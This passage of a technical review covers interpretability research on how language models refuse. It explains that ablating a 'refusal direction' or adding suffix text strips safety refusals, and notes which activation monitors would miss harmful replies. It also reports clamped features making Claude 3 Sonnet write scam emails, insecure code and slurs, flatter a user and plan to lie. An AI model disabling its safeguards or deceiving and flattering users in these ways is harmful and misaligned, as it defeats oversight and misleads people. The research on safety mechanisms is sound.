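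The experiment also wasn't designed to study failures that occur without intervention. Arditi and colleagues report that they removed harmful requests that a model was already inclined to answer from their validation and test data, which excluded cases where refusal had failed without intervention. They also had the models choose the most likely token every time, so random sampling could not produce a harmful reply. The results show what happens when the projection onto the refusal direction is zero, but not how often it gets close to zero in normal use.

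### Whether the edit creates its own effect

An edit to a direction can also change behavior through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$x \;\to\; (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x) \;\to\; y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The value of $h_1$ also depends on the input, but it does not affect the output. $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

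They use activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. Suppose the current input is 1 and we patch in the value along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, a mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$, from a run with input 5. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output $2h_2 + h_3$ becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses a difference in $h_1$, which the output ignores, to switch on $h_2$. It leaves $h_3$ unchanged, even though $h_3$ is what normally carries the input to the output, so the result can mislead us into thinking the patched direction does this.

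Ablation can be misleading in the same way. The table shows what happens to this network when the input is 5.

| Direction ablated | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_3$ alone | (5, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (2.5, −2.5, 5) | 0 |
| $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

All three ablations bring the output to zero, so each direction looks necessary. But ablating the mixture of $h_1$ and $h_2$ does this by giving $h_2$ a value that never occurs naturally, which cancels the real signal instead of removing it.

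Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Patching a direction they had trained in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that later computation can't read, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

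In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this last test also rejects good explanations. They apply it to $h_3$, the number that carries the signal in the tiny network. The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), and the part of $h_3$ in that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching in only that part from a run with input 5 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. Because $h_3$ keeps only 20% of its effect, the test would count it as an illusion. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patches in MLP layers changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that shifting the preference by almost half is a lot for one component, since several components usually contribute to a prediction.

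The disagreement is partly about what counts as a real part of a model. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the coordinates of their tiny network would make the misleading direction look like the genuine one. They still call it an illusion because they treat attention heads and MLP layers as meaningful units with different functions. Wu and colleagues regard it as only a fact about the geometry of the network's activations.

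The refusal experiments are less exposed to this problem than the GPT-2 example. They edit the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend because no signal at that token position can bypass it. Using a difference of means also offers some protection, because a dormant direction has the same value for both kinds of request and so contributes nothing to the difference. In the tiny network, the difference of means always points along (1, 0, 1), which excludes $h_2$. This protection applies only at the layer and position where the researchers measured the difference, but they ablated the direction everywhere.

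Choosing a direction by its effect can also exaggerate how much the model relies on it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove that the effects of separately patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole activation. If patching the whole moves a logit margin by 1, patching one part might move it by 3 while patching the rest moves it back by 2. Methods that reward larger effects tend to select such parts. On a movie-review task in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did.

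Tanyel and Ayvaz put the difference of means in another category, because computing it doesn't involve running the intervention. But Arditi and colleagues ran the intervention when choosing among their candidate directions, so a milder version of this bias may apply to their results.

The addition experiment is probably more likely than the ablation to activate a hidden pathway. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but influences behavior under an intervention. A request about yoga that carries the full harmful-request signal may never occur naturally, so the model's response to it could involve such a pathway. Ablation, by contrast, moves a harmful request toward values common on harmless ones.

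Comparing ablation with subtracting $r$ supports this. Both stop refusals about equally well, but in Gemma 7B, subtraction pushes the activations for harmless requests far outside their usual range. Subtraction also does more damage to Llama-3 8B's predictions. On the model's own replies to harmless requests, the average prediction error per token rises from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction.

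*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that nobody has an independent record of which interventions on real networks succeed for the right reason. But the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests when nobody intervenes, and ablating it leaves most other abilities intact. These facts make it likely that chat models use the direction when they refuse, though part of the measured effect could still come from the edit itself.

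### Results on newer models

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for larger or later ones. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on three Ouro models, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. Ablating one direction cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 13% in Ouro-1.4B. The effect was much smaller in the two "Thinking" versions, where the rate fell from 98% to 75% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 95% to 89% in the 2.6-billion-parameter one.

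Adding the direction raised refusals in all three, but in two of them it raised refusals of harmless requests about as much as refusals of harmful ones. The ablation acted on the state at full depth rather than throughout the model, which may explain some of the difference from the 2024 results. Even so, 89% of harmful requests were still refused after the direction was removed, so it is hardly necessary for refusal. The remaining refusals may depend on other directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different categories of refusal have distinct directions, and that several refusal components remain after ablation.

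## How many directions carry refusal

Arditi and colleagues kept only the best refusal direction they tried for each model, which leaves open whether other directions would work as well. Later researchers searched for more directions that control refusal and compared refusals that a model gives for different reasons.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, replaced the difference of means with a search. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step, using gradient descent, to lower a loss with three terms:

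$$L = L_{\text{ablation}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{addition}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

The ablation term is small if the model answers harmful requests when the direction is removed, and the addition term is small if the model refuses harmless requests when the direction is added. The retain term penalizes any change that ablation causes in replies to harmless requests.

In Llama-3 8B, ablating the resulting direction scored 80.3% on a measure of harmful compliance, compared with 79.7% for the difference of means. It also reduced the model's TruthfulQA score less, from 52.8 to 51.0, while ablating the difference of means reduced it to 48.7. Across models, the TruthfulQA loss was about 40% smaller on average. Some of the loss in the 2024 experiment therefore probably came from removing other information mixed into the difference of means, rather than from removing refusal itself.

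The same method can search for a whole region of directions. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every direction in the cone they span controls refusal:

$$\{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N : \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \quad \text{excluding zero}$$

The coefficients can't be negative, because reversing a vector that strengthens refusal would weaken it.

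The toy model can illustrate a two-dimensional cone. "Sorry" has the vector (1, 1, 0) and "Sure" has (0, 0, 0.5), so an activation of (1.5, 1.5, 4) gives them logits of 3 and 2. The cone between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) contains every direction in that plane with no negative coordinate. Ablating (1, 0, 0) lowers the "Sorry" logit to 1.5, and ablating (0.6, 0.8, 0) lowers it to 0.06. Ablating any direction in the cone lowers it to 1.5 or less, below the logit for "Sure", and adding any of these directions to the activation raises the "Sorry" logit. Ablating (0.6, −0.8, 0), which lies outside the cone, only lowers it to 2.94.

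Every direction in this cone passes both tests, even though the "Sorry" logit depends on only the direction halfway between the cone's edges. A cone can therefore exist around a single mechanism, but a single mechanism becomes a less plausible explanation as the cone's number of dimensions grows. If a refusal signal lies along one direction, the shares of it removed by ablating each of five perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one ablation removes no more than a fifth of the signal.

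Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. The weakest directions became less effective as the cones gained dimensions, especially in smaller models, and Gemma 2 2B's cone had clearly deteriorated by the fifth dimension. Adding the directions still induced refusal in nearly all the cones.

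### Directions that don't affect each other

Perpendicular directions can depend on each other, because ablating one changes what later layers compute. Suppose a layer reads the amount along (1, 0, 0) and adds the same amount along (0, 1, 0), so that an activation of (2, 0, 0) becomes (2, 2, 0). Ablating (1, 0, 0) before this layer reduces the activation to (0, 0, 0), so the layer adds nothing along (0, 1, 0).

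Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $r$ and $v$ satisfy it if, at every layer $l$ in a chosen set,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v)$$

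where $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ is the activation when $v$ has been ablated there and at earlier layers. In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the other is present.

An extra penalty pushed each new direction to be independent of the difference of means and of all directions found before it, and the search still found several that controlled refusal. Later directions were less effective than earlier ones, but still much more effective than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of the directions together produced more harmful compliance, and ablating four or more produced more than ablating the difference of means. Combining differences of means from several layers brought no such gain. The independent directions therefore seem to contribute separately to refusal.

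Two directions that pass this test could still share a cause. If an early harm signal writes to both, ablating one leaves the other unchanged, even though both would vanish without the signal. The two could also feed into the same later computation. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that training every direction on the same target replies may have limited how different the mechanisms could be. They produced the harmful targets by ablating the difference-of-means direction.

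Another test suggests that input text can also change the activation along these directions, without direct edits to the activations. The researchers searched for text that lowers the activation along the first independent direction when appended to a harmful request. The text they found did lower it, and the model complied 36% of the time, about as often as when they ablated the direction. Text found by such a search is very unusual, though, so this test doesn't measure how often the activation falls on ordinary requests.

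### Refusals for different reasons

Models also decline harmless requests, such as a request to transcribe a recording they can't hear. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 refusal categories in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover questions that treat the model as a person, requests beyond its abilities, and requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last category consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each category, the researchers computed a difference of means between 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 benign ones.

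In Gemma, the directions for two different categories typically have a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6. The hate-speech and crime directions are closer, at 0.92. The directions for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous are almost perpendicular, at −0.06. Sampling noise can't explain these differences, because directions from separate samples of the same category have average cosines of at least 0.95.

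A cosine of 0.5 is high for a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular. But 10 of the 11 categories used the same pool of benign prompts, which makes their directions more alike. If the averages for two refusal categories and the benign prompts were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between the two directions would be 0.5. Some of the similarity may come from the shared benign prompts rather than from a shared refusal signal.

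Adding the directions had similar effects despite their different angles. The test set contained 100 prompts that the models should refuse and 100 that they should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma raised refusals to at least 92% on both kinds of prompt. The other two models behaved similarly, except with the direction for incomplete requests, which left refusals at about 50% on Qwen.

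The results are this similar partly because the steering was strong enough to make the model refuse almost everything. At a lower strength, adding the hate-speech direction made Gemma refuse every benign prompt, while adding the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47%. The directions also produced different kinds of refusal. When a model was asked how to steal money from an old lady, adding the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it reply that it was an AI and couldn't steal. Adding the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it didn't understand.

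### Why removal gives different results

Ablating a direction was much less reliable than adding one. The table shows the percentage of each model's refusals that stopped when the researchers ablated various directions.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective single category | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Most effective single category | 91.8 | 39.8 | 14.1 |
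| Three prompts from each category, average of five samples | 35.0 | 37.9 | 45.8 |
| Short questions with clear refusals, average of five samples | 51.4 | 65.5 | 78.9 |
| 32 curated safety prompts | 87.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, which differ from its summary. The summary gives 73.5% for the most effective single category on Qwen, and 87.1% on Qwen and 81.1% on Gemma for a direction built from all 11 categories, which it presents as evidence of a shared refusal core. In the detailed results, 87.1% is the figure for the curated safety prompts, which all came from one dataset, WildGuardMix, and 81.1% is the figure for the best of the five samples of short questions.

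Mixing categories isn't enough to produce an effective direction. The even mixture beat each individual category on Gemma, but two categories beat it on Llama and three beat it on Qwen. On Qwen, the mixture's success rate also ranged from 16.8% to 63.8% depending on the sample of prompts.

The paper also reports that removing a safety-derived direction sharply reduces safety refusals. In that test, Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in each non-safety category, but no more than 15% in any safety category. The test probably used the direction from the curated prompts or a similar one, because that direction stopped 95.7% of Gemma's safety refusals, while the direction from the WildGuardMix category stopped only 2.5%. It is unclear why two directions from safety prompts in the same dataset performed so differently.

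How researchers choose a direction probably explains much of the difference from the 2024 results. Arditi and colleagues took candidate directions from many layers and positions and chose among them by testing the effects of ablation, whereas the 2026 study used one layer and position per model for all its categories. Most candidates fail this kind of test. When Wollschläger and colleagues applied the 2024 procedure to Qwen 2.5 7B, only one candidate reliably induced refusal and had acceptably small side effects when ablated.

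The 2024 finding therefore seems to hold for safety refusals if researchers choose the direction carefully. Non-safety refusals depend less on that direction, at least in some models. The curated direction stopped 75.7% of them in Qwen but only 25% in Gemma.

### Shared and specialized features

Sparse autoencoders offer an explanation for how many features can respond to one control. Since an SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of features, the difference between two averages is also a sum:

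$$r = \sum_i \Delta f_i\, d_i + \Delta\text{error}$$

Here $\Delta f_i$ is feature $i$'s average activation on refused requests minus its average on benign ones. A refusal direction is therefore a weighted combination of features, and adding it changes them all at once.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests this by finding the features that fire more often on refused prompts than on benign ones. For most categories, a sum of the top features closely matched the original direction, with average cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97. Adding the average direction of the top ten features also induced refusal, while random sets of ten had much weaker effects. Ten worked best because smaller sets gave unstable results and larger ones brought in irrelevant features.

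The researchers describe a core of features that all 11 categories share and a tail of specialized ones, such as features for requests to draw pictures or predict stock prices. They report that, depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of each category's top 1,000 features are common to all 11. These counts can't be right, because some pairs of categories share only 731 to 787. A shared core is plausible, but its size is unknown, and even the corrected overlap is weak evidence about the ten features that matter most for steering.

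A simplified model with three features shows how a core and a tail could make adding easier than removing. The core feature causes refusal whenever it exceeds 1.5. The other two, a hate-speech feature and an unclear-request feature, affect only the wording. The three features have perpendicular directions, and all are zero on harmless requests.

| Case | Core | Hate speech | Unclear request | Refuses? |
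|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech request | 3 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Unclear request | 3 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Harmless request, hate-speech direction added at strength 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Hate-speech request, hate-speech direction ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Unclear request, hate-speech direction ablated | 1.92 | −1.44 | 4 | Yes |

The hate-speech direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the unclear-request direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.36. Adding either one at a strength of 5 raises the core to 3 and causes a refusal, though the two refusals differ in style. Ablating the hate-speech direction on an unclear request removes only 36% of the core, which isn't enough to stop the refusal. A researcher can compensate for a poorly aligned direction by adding more of it, but ablation can only remove the activation's component along that direction.

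This model predicts that each direction will at least stop refusals in its own category, but on Gemma the hate-speech direction stopped only 0.6% of safety refusals, a group that includes hate speech. Something else must have made the Gemma directions ineffective, perhaps the layer and position where the researchers measured them.

The advantage of adding over removing also depends on adding a large amount. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for single features in Gemma 2 2B. Amplifying other features that suppress a refusal feature reliably turned that feature off and made the model comply. On altered prompts that no longer triggered refusal, clamping one feature back to its value on the original prompt restored refusal in only 27 of 182 cases. A feature can be necessary for refusal on some prompts without being enough to cause it once the other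 activations have changed.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed text that follows it.

The researchers calculated one average activation for harmful requests that the models refused and another for harmless requests that they answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for requests that the models had wrongly answered or refused. At the end of the request, harmful requests that a model had answered were mostly closer to the harmful average. At the end of the fixed text that follows the request, they were closer to the harmless average. Harmless requests that a model had refused showed the reverse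 pattern. This suggests that the models mainly represent harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal a few tokens later. Consistent with this, leaving out the fixed text cut Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction at each position. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a test in which harmfulness and refusal would lead to different answers. They asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mainly makes it more likely to decline.

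*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also distinguishes harm features from refusal features, and finds that more than 60% of the refusal features overlap across different harmful instructions. Zhao and colleagues similarly report that refusal directions vary less across types of risk than harmfulness directions do. These findings are compatible with the differences among the 11 categories, because the largest differences are between safety refusals and refusals for other reasons.

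Because recognizing harm and refusing are separate stages, an unprompted failure could begin at either one. Zhao and colleagues took harmful requests that the models had answered and classified them using the activation at the end of the request. The classifier labeled 93.9% of them harmful for Llama-2, but only 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Llama-2's errors therefore seem to arise mostly after it has recognized the harm. In the other two models, the harm signal may often have been too weak, although the classifier's threshold could also explain the lower rates.

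### Features that stay silent until others are removed

Some features may matter for refusal even though they are inactive when the model refuses. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for SAE features whose removal changed refusals into harmful replies in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. They started with features close to the refusal direction and discarded those that had little effect on the probability of "I", a common first word in refusals, which left 2,538 features for Gemma and 110 for Llama.

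Many of these features, 1,656 for Gemma and 77 for Llama, were inactive on the prompts where they seemed to matter. When the researchers left them out of the ablation, the number of prompts that produced harmful replies fell from about 280 to 103 for Gemma and from about 600 to 372 for Llama, even though setting an inactive feature to zero should do nothing. Prakash and colleagues conclude that removing the active features allows the inactive ones to switch on and compensate, so both groups have to be removed.

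In a control test, ablating equal numbers of random active features produced harmful replies on five prompts for Gemma and none for Llama, so the selected features do have a special role in refusal. The exact number of selected features is less meaningful, because SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

It is less certain whether the silent features are a natural backup. In Llama, 74% of them became active on special formatting tokens after the ablation, nearly all of those on the token that marks the beginning of the text. The model hasn't processed any of the request at that position, so the features can't be responding to its harmfulness there and may instead be reacting to the ablation itself. In Gemma, the silent features became active on a wider range of tokens, and forcing them on made the model refuse a question about the benefits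 of meditation.

If refusal has backups that are inactive in a normal run, an attribution computed from that run would miss them, because inactive features contribute nothing to the sum. Backups would also change which failures are likely. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request only when four refusal signals all fail, and each fails independently on 1 in 100 harmful requests. All four would fail together by chance on 1 in 100 million. If an upstream error also disabled all four on 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, it would account for nearly every case where the model complies.

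## Experiments that clamp one feature

The refusal experiments mostly removed something that helps prevent harmful replies. By clamping one SAE feature to a high value, a researcher can instead make a model produce content it otherwise would not have. Of all the interventions, this is the closest to a single big jump, in which one term is extreme and the rest are ordinary.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

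Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, roughly 65% of the features never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working ones. The researchers interpreted features mainly by looking at the texts that activated them most strongly. For one feature, these were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The same feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

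The researchers set each clamp to a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training text and applied it at every token position. They left the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so clamping a feature to the value it already has changes nothing.

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation led the model to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic kept a public demonstration of the feature online for 24 hours. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

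Clamping a feature can also cause a specific mistake. One feature responds to functions that add numbers. With this feature clamped to five times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and explained that the function returns a sum.

### Clamps on safety-relevant features

Templeton and colleagues did the same with features related to deception, insecure code, and other risks. The table gives each clamp as a multiple of the feature's observed maximum.

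| Feature | Clamp | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Scam emails | 10× | Wrote an email asking for $1,000,000, after refusing the same request without the clamp |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | Called a user an "unmatched genius" for claiming to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Code errors | 3× | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Code errors | −5× | Gave the output that faulty code would have produced without its bug |
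| Unsafe code | 5× | Wrote a program with a memory bug that it normally avoids |
| Secrecy | 5× | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Hatred and slurs | 20× | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Internal conflict | 2× | Admitted that it could not really forget a word, after claiming otherwise without the clamp |

These are example replies without success rates, so they show that each effect is possible but not how reliably it occurs. The negative clamp can't correspond to any natural state, because the encoder's ReLU never outputs a negative number. The scam email was for a vague request to "send money to me", a fairly mild test of the model's safeguards.

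In the hateful-text case, clamping one feature to 20 times its maximum activation still didn't fully control the model. The model criticized itself, which suggests that other components were still counteracting the abusive output. The researchers note that the result doesn't mean the model would normally write racist text, since the clamp forces behavior it was trained to resist.

Large perturbations along unrelated directions can also disturb a model's safety behavior, so random controls matter for clamping too. Templeton and colleagues made a different comparison that partly addresses this concern. For each of seven features, they built an alternative direction by subtracting average activations on a few examples, then tuned its strength by hand. The alternative worked about as well in two cases and failed in five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. The effects therefore depend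 on the direction, at least for these seven features, which the researchers had chosen because clamping them worked.

### Why a large clamp dominates

Suppose the activation at some token has a length of 100, and clamping a feature to its observed maximum would add a perpendicular vector of length 20. Later layers rescale the total before using it. If they always rescale it to a length of 100, the two parts end up with these lengths:

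| Clamp | Feature's part | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1× | 19.6 | 98.1 |
| 5× | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| 10× | 89.4 | 44.7 |
| 100× | 99.9 | 5.0 |

At 10×, the feature's part is twice as large as the rest of the activation. The rest has also lost more than half its length, even though the researcher didn't change it directly.

This can reverse the model's choice of the next word. Suppose that at 1×, the rest of the activation favors a relevant word over "bridge" by 5 logit points, while the feature favors "bridge" by 1. The relevant word leads by 4 points, and in a choice between the two, the model picks "bridge" about 2% of the time. At 10×, the feature's push grows to 4.6 points and the other shrinks to 2.3, so the model picks "bridge" about 91% of the time. (This ignores how the layers in between would respond.)

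Applying the clamp at every token position also strengthens its effect, because attention heads in later layers receive the same signal from all the earlier text. Once the model has written a sentence about the bridge, that sentence becomes part of its input and makes further mentions more likely.

At 100×, only 5% of the original signal remains in this example, so the model can barely use the text it is supposed to answer. Templeton and colleagues report that clamps this extreme typically produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. The figures in the table depend on the made-up length of 20, but a large enough clamp on any feature will crowd out the rest of the activation.

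### Why the natural range is usually not enough

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature beyond its natural range to produce the corresponding behavior. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active alongside several related ones, while a clamp changes only one. If a single feature were normally responsible for a behavior, clamping it within its natural range should often be enough.

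At the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were the Golden Gate Bridge feature, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for the names of specific bridges, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Suppose ten such features each add 1 point to a logit at their usual maximum. Ordinary text about the bridge would then add 10 points. A researcher who clamps only one of the features has to set it to 10× its usual maximum to get the same total.

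In that case, the clamp would match the size of a natural signal but not its composition. The ten features in the natural signal would also share a cause, since a mention of the bridge in the text activates all of them. Clamping can't distinguish these possibilities, because it replaces whatever normally produces the signal with one very large term.

The number of related features also depends on the SAE. One San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature SAE corresponds to two features in the 4-million-feature SAE and eleven in the 34-million-feature SAE. If a concept's signal is split among more features, each feature may need a larger clamp to have the same effect on the same model.

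### Forcing a feature high and finding it high

The main objection to using clamps to explain rare failures is that they measure the wrong probability. A clamping experiment measures how likely harm is when a feature is forced high. To explain failures that occur without intervention, we need to know how likely the feature was to be high when harm occurred. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{high} \mid \text{harm}) = \frac{P(\text{harm} \mid \text{high})\; P(\text{high})}{P(\text{harm})}$$

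Suppose a feature guarantees a harmful response whenever it exceeds a certain level, but without clamping it exceeds that level in only one of every 10⁹ responses. If one in 10⁵ responses is harmful, the feature exceeds that level in $10^{-9} / 10^{-5} = 10^{-4}$ of the harmful ones. Its activation above that level can therefore explain at most one in 10,000 harmful responses, even though clamping it there would produce harm every time.

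Lower levels of the same feature could matter much more. The table compares three possible levels, with the same overall failure rate of one in 10⁵.

| Level of the feature | How often it occurs | Chance of harm at that level | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 1 in 10⁹ responses | 100% | 0.01% |
| High | 1 in 10⁶ responses | 10% | 1% |
| Slightly raised | 1 in 1,000 responses | 0.5% | 50% |

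Half of all failures occur at the slightly raised level, but a researcher who clamped the feature there and read 20 replies would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing harmful. Looking only for dramatic effects therefore favors states that rarely occur.

The formula also requires the harm rate under a clamp to match the harm rate when the feature is high naturally. The natural rate could be higher if related features also change in ways that make harm more likely, or lower if the feature rises in response to a harmful request that also triggers refusal. Even if the feature is high in half of all failures, an upstream variable might have raised it and caused the harm through another route. A clamp within the natural range can test whether the feature has an effect of its own.

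The share of failures that a feature could explain by exceeding its observed maximum depends on how much text was examined and on the tail of the feature's distribution. If a researcher records a feature on a billion independent tokens, the chance that a new token exceeds the maximum is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 in a billion. At most 1.5 in a million 500-token replies would then contain such a token. If all of those replies were harmful, they could make up 15% of failures that occur once in 10⁵ replies. With the Pareto tail from the earlier examples, values ten times the maximum would be about 316 times rarer and could explain at most one failure in about 2,000. With a normal tail, values that high would essentially never occur.

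For Claude 3 Sonnet, a feature's highest value in real conversations could also be above or below the published maximum. The published maximums come from the SAE's training text, which didn't include any of the chat-formatted data that developers use to fine-tune the model.

Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE is unlikely to have a dedicated feature for a concept that is too rare in the training data. They estimate that an SAE would need on the order of a billion working features to have one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens, compared with the 12 million in their largest SAE. If a harmful behavior depends on a concept that rare, there may be no single feature to clamp.

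The researchers say that the existence of harmful features shouldn't be surprising, and that a more interesting question is when they become active.

### Removing features at their ordinary strength

Templeton and colleagues also set each active feature to zero, which keeps it within its natural range, and measured how the next-token prediction changed. In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features with the largest effects on the correct answer, Sacramento, represented California, capitals, Los Angeles, the Los Angeles Lakers and Bryant.

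Some of these features were not strongly active, with the Lakers feature ranking 70th by activation and the California feature 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. Across two detailed examples, the effect of removing a feature had a correlation of 0.12 with its activation and 0.81 with an attribution that also included the feature's influence on the output.

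The researchers describe the Bryant example as somewhat cherry-picked, and it concerns a correct answer rather than a harmful one. But it shows that several moderately active features can together determine an output. If some harmful replies are produced the same way, a monitor that checks only for extreme activations would miss them.

### Side effects and incoherence

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a quantitative follow-up, varied the strength of 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet from −20 to 20. Most of the features concerned social bias or political views. For all 29, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed fairly stable between roughly −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

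The follow-up describes adding a constant along each feature's direction rather than clamping the feature, so its scale may not match the earlier one exactly. If the scales are similar, the scam-email and hateful-text clamps were strong enough to damage the model's general abilities as well as change the targeted behavior.

Durmus and colleagues (2024) show the loss of coherence in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They asked the model to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" while strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the model offered completions with both "he" and "she". At a strength of 5, it used "she" and commented on the history of nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and discussed the number of men in elementary teaching.

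Even within the range that preserved general knowledge, some features affected answers on other subjects. Raising the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic estimated these figures from ten sampled answers per question, so small differences may be noise.

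Prompts also caused unrelated effects like these, without any artificial edit. Durmus and colleagues instructed the model to hold various views on abortion, then asked it about immigration. The share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.5%, depending on the instruction. At least some of steering's side effects may therefore reflect associations the model already had between political views.

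*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports results on refusal similar to this trade-off between less biased answers and worse performance. Bad behavior under a strong clamp may therefore come from the feature, from general damage to the model, or from both. Testing unrelated abilities at the same clamp strength helps distinguish these causes.

### Whether a feature's name predicts its effect

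Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly, but the name can be misleading when the feature is only weakly active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts matched each of four features' descriptions. Texts that activated a feature strongly matched its description well, while those that activated it weakly matched less closely. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

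The researchers are less concerned about weak activations because strong ones affect behavior most. That is reasonable for a steering experiment, but a study of rare failures also has to consider how often each activation level occurs. If failures mostly happen when a feature is slightly raised, the 20 examples that activate it most strongly may poorly reflect what it is doing during those failures.

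When a feature is named after the texts that activate it, the name may not describe its effect on the output. For example, the feature for gender-bias awareness fires on discussions of gender bias, but strengthening it raised the model's bias score. Anthropic suggests that the feature may make the model overemphasize gender in its answers.

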